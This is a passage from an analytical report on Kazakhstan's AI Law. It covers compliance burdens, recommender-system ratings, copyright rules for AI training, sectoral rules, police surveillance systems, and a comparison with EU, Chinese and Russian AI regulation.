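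Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect this burden to affect small businesses especially, since many have no compliance procedures to adapt. The text of the law supports this view. Smaller businesses face lower fines, but the duties in Article 15 apply regardless of size, so a start-up that owns a medical chatbot must run the same kind of risk-management process as a large hospital group. However, the amount of documentation depends on the system's effect on people, so a harmless product should need little. A small firm that only subscribes to someone else's system may also count as a user, with far fewer duties, though it may need a lawyer to find out because the law does not define owners and possessors.

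For many small firms, a year of compliance would probably cost more than the fine for a first offence, so the fine alone gives them little reason to comply. Larger companies have more to lose. Khamidullina and Greshnikov think that attention from regulators, the public and the media could harm a bank, a telecoms operator or a digital platform more than the fine would. Astana Hub claims in a blog post that most companies do not know the law applies to them. This is plausible for firms that bought AI as part of ordinary software, but confirming it would take a survey.

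Khamidullina and Greshnikov also see benefits for business. They argue that formal rules make the legal environment more predictable, and that investors and technology partners often treat clear regulation as a key factor in entering a market. They add that companies already faced many of these risks under older laws. The argument about investors is reasonable in general, but it fits this law less well because the law leaves key roles undefined, as Khamidullina and Greshnikov themselves complain. Investors gain little predictability if they cannot tell which duties a start-up has, though the detailed rules could change that.

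Kazakhstan's financial regulator has chosen not to add AI rules for banks for now. Its chair, Madina Abylkasymova, said in 2025 that it would impose no artificial constraints until uniform global standards exist, because the rules on cybersecurity, data protection and risk management apply whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. The Times of Central Asia reports that about 75% of the country's banks use AI and that 88% plan to expand their use. It warns that "European-style" restrictions could push smaller firms out of the market. This warning is about possible further rules, so it is not evidence that the AI Law itself has this effect.

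Business groups took part in the consultations on the bill, and employers' representatives signed a declaration on AI at work in October 2026. Their participation does not show that they agreed with every duty in the final law.

### Recommender systems

Owners of online shops and news sites may rate the feeds that suggest products or articles as low-autonomy, because the customer makes the final choice of what to click or buy. GRATA International calls this a fundamental legal error. The feed selects what the customer sees in milliseconds, before any employee can check the result.

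GRATA's reading fits the text better. The platform's staff can later remove a suggestion or change the algorithm, so medium autonomy is the natural rating.

The rating has less effect than one would expect from the dispute over it. Article 17(3) prohibits any AI system with one of the seven banned functions, at any level of autonomy, so a feed that manipulates people is illegal even if a person approves every item in it. This contradicts GRATA's account, in which companies feel safe with a low rating because the bans mainly target high-autonomy systems. The AI Law also attaches no separate duties to low or medium autonomy.

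Platforms have more reason to worry about the wording of the bans. The ban on scoring people covers scores based on their "known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics". A feed that sorts customers by their past clicks and presumed tastes arguably scores them in this way. The ban applies even if nobody is disadvantaged, so a literal reading could outlaw ordinary personalised shopping. A court would probably read it more narrowly, but until one does, platforms face the same uncertainty as banks that score borrowers.

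### Training AI on other people's works

The rule on training data is much more favorable to developers. They may train on other people's works unless the rights holder has objected in machine-readable form. They cannot rely on the existing copyright exceptions for education and science, but they have little need for them because Article 23 also treats training as separate from the uses that copyright reserves to authors, such as reproduction and distribution.

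Smyshlyayeva defended both choices in the Senate. She said nobody could check prohibitions by hand because AI systems process millions of items. She compared training to a person learning from works of art, and argued that the system makes only a temporary copy and does not reproduce the work. The comparison is contestable, since models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The owner of a model that did so could not easily rely on the training rule, because reproducing a work is a separate act from training on it.

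An author's prohibition is also difficult to enforce. Wolters Kluwer observed that no mechanism yet existed for complying with machine-readable prohibitions. Article 22 leaves the procedure for these to the AI ministry. Wolters Kluwer also noted that the power to forbid training resembles a new exclusive right, which neither the Civil Code nor the copyright law recognises. If training does not affect the author's exclusive rights, it is unclear which right a developer infringes by ignoring the prohibition. The author may never discover the infringement because, as Smyshlyayeva said, people cannot check what a model was trained on.

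Article 27 gives owners and holders of data libraries (structured collections of training data) a stronger position. They can control how others use their libraries for training and obtain information about the resulting models to check that developers respect the terms. The article gives no such rights to a novelist whose book a developer copied from a website.

Senator Assem Rakhmetova asked how authors would be compensated and whether licences or platforms would let them monitor the use of their works. Mun replied that AI needs a lot of information to develop and that authors can forbid the use of their works. He said a platform where authors could earn money was a good idea for the future. The AI Law therefore gives authors no right to payment. They could try to sell permission after forbidding free use, but developers have little reason to buy it while prohibitions are so hard to enforce.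 The rule keeps costs low for Kazakh start-ups at the authors' expense.

Businesses that publish AI-made material are also uncertain how much human creativity copyright requires. Smyshlyayeva said that the prompt for a three-minute video can run to 100 or 200 pages and contain all the director's ideas, while a one-line request for a video about autumn has no creative value. Most commercial work falls between these two examples, and she acknowledged that there were still no successful court cases anywhere in the world.

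### Sectoral rules since the law took effect

Industry bodies and ministries have begun to fill some of these gaps, with varying legal force. Slegina's article in the newspaper Vremya, *В Казахстане утвердили правила применения ИИ на производстве* (2026), has a headline about approved rules for AI in industry, but it describes a declaration on AI in labour relations that state bodies, employers and trade unions signed in Astana in October. Under the declaration, people should keep the right to make the final decisions that affect workers, and retraining should come before technological change. These principles address people whom the AI Law protects poorly, such as employees whose performance is rated by their employer's software, but a declaration gives them a weaker basis for a complaint than a statute would.

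The healthcare bill of November 2026 goes further, since its safety requirements would have the force of law. *Kazakhstan Moves to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Pokidaev, 2026) also describes rules that the health ministry drafted in May. The draft would require clinical tests of AI systems' diagnostic accuracy, a register of approved systems, and safety monitoring of systems in use.

These rules would correct two weaknesses of the AI Law in one field. Owners could no longer put a system to use on their own judgement alone, and the tests would measure errors that a system makes while it is working, which the AI Law's risk level does not cover. Such errors can do more harm than a crash. Cerebra, for example, looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and has analysed those of more than 23,500 patients since September 2025. A 

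patient could die if the program missed a stroke, whereas a crash would delay the doctors.

It is still unclear how much of this will become binding law. During the debate, the deputy Asylkhan Kozhakhmetov proposed writing the basic principles of AI use directly into legislation. The first vice-minister of healthcare, Timur Sultangaziyev, replied that applications would have to be proven effective in pilot projects before wider use. The bill has two readings left, and one deputy expects parliament to finish work on it by the end of 2026.

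At parliamentary hearings on digitalising the economy, Smyshlyayeva presented eight steps for adapting legislation to new technology, including giving pilot projects a legal status and no longer keeping paper duplicates, Astana TV reported in *«ИИ-Курултай» против бюрократии* on 4 December 2026. A clear status could help small developers in particular. They can now run controlled trials on the national AI platform, but the AI Law has no general rules for tests with real customers.

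## State surveillance and comparison with the EU, China and Russia

The seven bans in Article 17(3) apply to the state as well as to companies, because the AI Law has no general exemption for the police or the security services. In practice, the bans restrict the state very little, and none mentions live face recognition in public places.

### Exceptions to the bans

The bans on scoring people and on reading their emotions without consent apply "except in cases provided for by the laws" of Kazakhstan. Elsewhere the AI Law uses the broader term "legislation", which also covers ministerial rules, so the AI ministry probably cannot create an exception by its own order. But parliament can create one for any purpose, and the AI Law does not require it to add safeguards such as a court's permission. The need for parliament's approval is a weak check because the country's parliamentary elections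 are "neither free nor fair", according to *Freedom on the Net 2025*, a report by Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom.

Some police software may already come close to breaching these two bans. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026), investigators received a "digital assistant" in June 2025 that transcribes interviews and analyses speech patterns and behavioural signals to flag possible inconsistencies. If it treats a nervous voice as a signal, it differs little from emotion recognition, even if its purpose is to find contradictions. The interior ministry also uses "predictive analytics", but the institute does not specify whether the software predicts where crimes such as burglaries will happen or ranks residents by their past behaviour. Only the ranking would count as scoring people, and the police would need a statute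 that allows it. As of July 2026, the institute had found no statute that specifically authorises or restricts AI in criminal investigations.

The ban on biometric sorting has a different weakness, because it covers systems that infer people's race, political views or religion from their biometric data only if the purpose is discrimination. If the police used cameras to pick out passers-by who appeared to belong to a certain ethnic group, and said they were searching for a suspect, a victim would have to show that the real purpose was to discriminate. This is very hard for an outsider to prove. Article 6 forbids discrimination whatever its purpose, but as a general principle, not as a ban on a type of system.

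This ban does not cover live face recognition that only matches faces to a list of wanted people, because that identifies people without classifying them. The closest rule is the ban on collecting personal data unlawfully. However, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice points out that the personal data law lets law enforcement agencies collect data without consent and does not apply to intelligence work or operational searches. The Digital Code allows biometric identification only where legislation provides for it, which is a weak restriction if a ministerial rule is enough.

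### Cameras and policing

The interior ministry runs the national video monitoring system, Safe City, together with the National Security Committee (the main intelligence service) and the digital ministry. The system's software recognises faces and vehicles, detects unattended objects and analyses how people behave in public. Police officers in control centres receive the data in real time. In late 2024 Kazakhstan had about 1.4 million surveillance cameras, at least 19,000 of them with AI functions.

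Sergek, a separate traffic system, started in Astana in 2017 and later spread to Almaty and Shymkent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the authorities also used it to check whether drivers had left their usual routes in breach of movement restrictions. The AI Law would not clearly prevent a similar change of purpose, because it requires owners to consider foreseeable misuse but does not forbid them from putting a system to a new use.

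A third system, Qorgau, detects traffic violations and alerts nearby officers. Officers carry about 21,000 tablets with AI functions and wear video badges. The authorities plan to add face recognition to the badges, which would let officers use it wherever they go.

People can do little to avoid the cameras. Tokayev signed an amendment to the law on preventing offences that bans clothing that interferes with face recognition in public places, with exceptions for medical and professional reasons but not religious ones. The AI law gives only users the right to refuse to interact with AI, and someone who walks past a camera is unlikely to count as one. The law's risk classification does not protect them either, because it does not account for harm from a system that is running normally, such as a false match that leads the police to detain the wrong person.

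### State data on the national AI platform

State bodies must share data with the operator of the national AI platform. They must also form data libraries under requirements that the government approves. Salimgerei and colleagues ask which databases the duty to share covers and whether they include personal information about the population.

Articles 10 and 27 of the enacted law require compliance with personal data legislation, so personal data can enter the platform whenever that legislation allows it. Salimgerei and colleagues also wanted the law to make the platform's operator liable for data protection breaches and to specify the operator's legal form, so that the state could not appoint a private company. Parliament adopted neither proposal. The government chooses the operator, which only has to be a legal entity. The liability clause would probably have added little, since the personal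 data law applies to the operator anyway. Their proposal for a yearly government report to parliament on AI policy might have been more useful, because it would have given outsiders a regular chance to ask what the platform holds.

The AI Law exempts "special state bodies", chiefly the intelligence services and the State Guard Service, from sharing data with the operator and from forming data libraries, but not from the seven bans. The exemption probably keeps secret files off the platform. Citizens may worry more that the law does not restrict what these bodies may obtain from the platform. The police are not special state bodies, so in principle they have to share their data.

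### What rights groups and the government say

Rights groups seem to have commented much less on the AI Law than on surveillance in general. One exception is ICNL's fairly favourable comparison of the law with others in Eurasia. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that civil society organisations fear Safe City threatens privacy and freedom of religion. They also object to Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones, and accuse the authorities of using it against activists and journalists without effective judicial oversight. bne IntelliNews' *Is Kazakhstan building a digital utopia, or a China-style surveillance state?* warns that many of the government's digital projects depend on centralising citizens' data. That criticism also applies to the national AI platform.

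Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Again Labeled a “Not Free” Country for Internet Freedom* reports that Freedom House gave the country 37 points out of 100, including 11 out of 40 for users' rights. Those scores cover a period before parliament passed the AI Law, so they cannot show its effects. Civicus Monitor's *Kazakhstan* (2026) covers June 2025 to January 2026, when parliament debated and passed the law, but focuses on pressure on the media, a law on LGBTQI+ "propaganda" and criminal cases against activists. These assessments matter for the AI Law mainly because limits on its exceptions depend on a parliament, courts and press that could challenge the police.

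UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has a more cooperative role. In January 2026 the foreign ministry announced a partnership with UNESCO's local office to assess how ready Kazakhstan is to use AI ethically. Assessing the country's readiness does not mean endorsing the law, although the headline of The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* mentions both.

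The government says that citizens keep full protection over their personal data. This addresses worries about companies better than worries about the police, because the personal data law largely exempts the police from asking for consent. Officials defend surveillance mainly by citing its results. Safe City reportedly helped the police detain more than 500 wanted people between June 2024 and June 2025, and it helped find missing people during the World Nomad Games in Astana. These are real benefits, but the figures leave out false matches, so they do not show how many innocent people the police stopped.

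The Digital Code gives the government a stronger argument. Since July 2026, anyone subject to a fully automated decision can ask for the main factors behind it and, if it affects their rights, for a human review. This helps a borrower whom a bank's program rejects automatically, but not someone whom an officer detains after a false match, because the officer made the decision.

### Four forms of regulation

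Officials prefer to compare Kazakhstan with the EU, while critics of its surveillance cameras compare it with China. Russia is also a natural comparison because it shares a legal tradition and a common market with Kazakhstan.

| | Kazakhstan | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One short general law | One detailed general law | Separate rules for different services | Framework law on large models |
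| Basis for stricter duties | Effect of a breakdown, for a few duties | Intended use | Influence on public opinion | Size and status of the model |
| Police use of live face recognition | No specific limit in the AI Law | Ban with exceptions | Must serve public security | No specific AI rules |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory for imitations of people and events | Compulsory | Compulsory, with checks by platforms | Voluntary |
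| Penalties | Small fixed fines | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Fines and suspensions under several laws | No specific penalties yet |

China has no general AI statute. It has issued separate binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, "deep synthesis" (such as deepfakes) and generative AI in 2023, and labelling in 2025. This lets regulators write precise duties for each technology, but the rules overlap.

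Russia first proposed a broader law than it passed. *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) summarises the bill that Russia's digital ministry published in March 2026. The bill defined developers, operators, owners and users separately, which Kazakhstan's law does not do. It also required that citizens be told when AI made an autonomous decision affecting their rights, and it allowed only officially "trusted" models in state information systems and critical infrastructure.

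Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* describes a consultation with more than 150 experts, who warned of higher costs and slower product launches. Much of the anger was about the requirement that "sovereign" and "national" models go through every stage of development in Russia on Russian data. The oil company Rosneft called this technically unworkable, and several associations said that no existing Russian model would qualify. The Association of European Businesses said that "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" are not a legal category and cannot be used to decide whether a model may enter the market.

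By June the Russian government had shifted its focus to large models and dropped the idea of banning foreign ones, according to BFM.ru's *Российский законопроект об ИИ сместил фокус на фундаментальные языковые модели* (2026). The State Duma, Russia's lower house, passed the law on 8 July. President Vladimir Putin signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July, Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported. The law covers only models that have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), can handle many tasks and can serve as a basis for other software. A company that uses AI for a single function therefore has little to do to comply, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains.

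Russia's law met only some of the objections from business. It dropped the trusted models and the detailed rules on liability, and it now lets national models contain foreign components under an open-source licence, but it kept the test of traditional values. The government may also reserve certain fields for sovereign or national models, although models already in use there can generally stay until September 2032 if their data remain in Russia. Kazakhstan's AI Law has no values test and no preference for domestic models, so it is considerably more open to foreign suppliers.

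Russia's broader plan may return. Pepeliaev Group treats the Russian law as a narrowed version of the earlier bill, but Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) lists the March draft as a separate bill still in progress.

### Risk and limits on the state

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use, for instance in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Providers must show that such a system meets requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight before they sell it. Amendments in 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Kazakhstan's much lighter risk-management duties have applied since January 2026, almost two years before the EU's.

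Chinese rules are strictest for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must register their algorithms with the state and undergo security assessments. The main aim is political stability, although the rules on recommendation algorithms also protect consumers and delivery workers. Kazakhstan based its risk levels on its own rules for classifying information systems rather than on the EU or Chinese model, which explains why breakdowns feature so prominently in them.

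Kazakhstan differs most from the EU on face recognition. The EU's AI Act forbids police to use it live in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority. Under these rules, the search for missing people at the World Nomad Games might have been lawful, but a general search for everyone on a wanted list would not have been.

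Kazakhstan's law is stricter than the EU's AI Act on two other points. The EU's act exempts systems used only for national security or defence, whereas Kazakhstan's bans formally cover its intelligence services. The EU also bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, while Kazakhstan requires consent for it everywhere unless another law provides otherwise. These protections are fragile because a single statute can remove the consent requirement and no independent body checks whether the intelligence services obey the bans.

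China's Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras that identify people in public places only where public security requires them, and it requires signs. The public security condition is vague, but Kazakhstan's AI Law has no such condition. *Russia's AI Integration in Criminal Justice* (2026), from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, reports that only a patchwork of general laws governs Russia's use of AI in criminal justice, including mass face recognition and predictive policing. Kazakhstan is closest to Russia in this respect, because in both countries what limits there are on the police come mainly from laws that are not specific to AI.

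### Labels and penalties

Kazakhstan's labelling rule resembles those of the EU and China, which also combine machine-readable marks with visible notices. China goes further by requiring platforms to check uploaded files for hidden marks and label content they suspect is AI-made. Kazakhstan does not require platforms to do this, so a deepfake that loses its label before it reaches a social network can circulate there without one.

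Russia's March bill would have required platforms with more than 100,000 daily Russian users to check for labels and either add missing ones or delete the content. The final law is much milder. From March 2027, owners of large models and of platforms with over 500,000 daily users must make labelling possible, but users may decide whether to label, according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). In August, a working group of a presidential council proposed requiring users to label. CNews reported in *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026) that experts doubted this would work against deepfakes. Kazakhstan's senators had raised similar doubts a year earlier.

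Kazakhstan differs from the EU even more clearly in its penalties. A company that uses a banned practice in the EU risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Kazakhstan's fines under Article 641-1 stay below $2,000 and do not cover simply operating a banned system. Chinese regulators can suspend a service, and serious breaches of the personal information law can cost a company 5% of its annual turnover. Russia's law provides for liability, but SL Legal notes that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties.

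### How European is the law?

Commentators often compare the AI Law with the EU's. Unicase's *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026* does so without claiming that one was the model for the other, but the texts leave little doubt that the drafters borrowed from the EU. Five of the seven bans match subjects in the EU's list: manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, biometric sorting and emotion recognition. Article 18 follows the EU's article on risk management almost step by step and uses the same phrase, "appropriate and targeted risk management measures". The description of the national AI platform as a controlled environment for a limited time closely resembles the EU's definition of a regulatory sandbox. The rule that authors can use a machine-readable notice to forbid training on their works also has a counterpart in the EU's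 2019 copyright directive.

Kazakhstan's law defines AI in nearly the same words as Russia's new law, which describes it as technological solutions that simulate human cognitive functions and achieve results comparable to or exceeding those of human intellectual activity. Russia probably influenced Kazakhstan's wording, since its Moscow law of 2020 already used a similar formula. The EU's definition does not compare machines with people.

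Kazakhstan's law also omits most of what makes the EU's rules enforceable, above all the proof of compliance required before sale and the large fines. It is therefore fair to call the bans and risk management steps "modelled on the EU's act", but misleading to describe the whole law that way.
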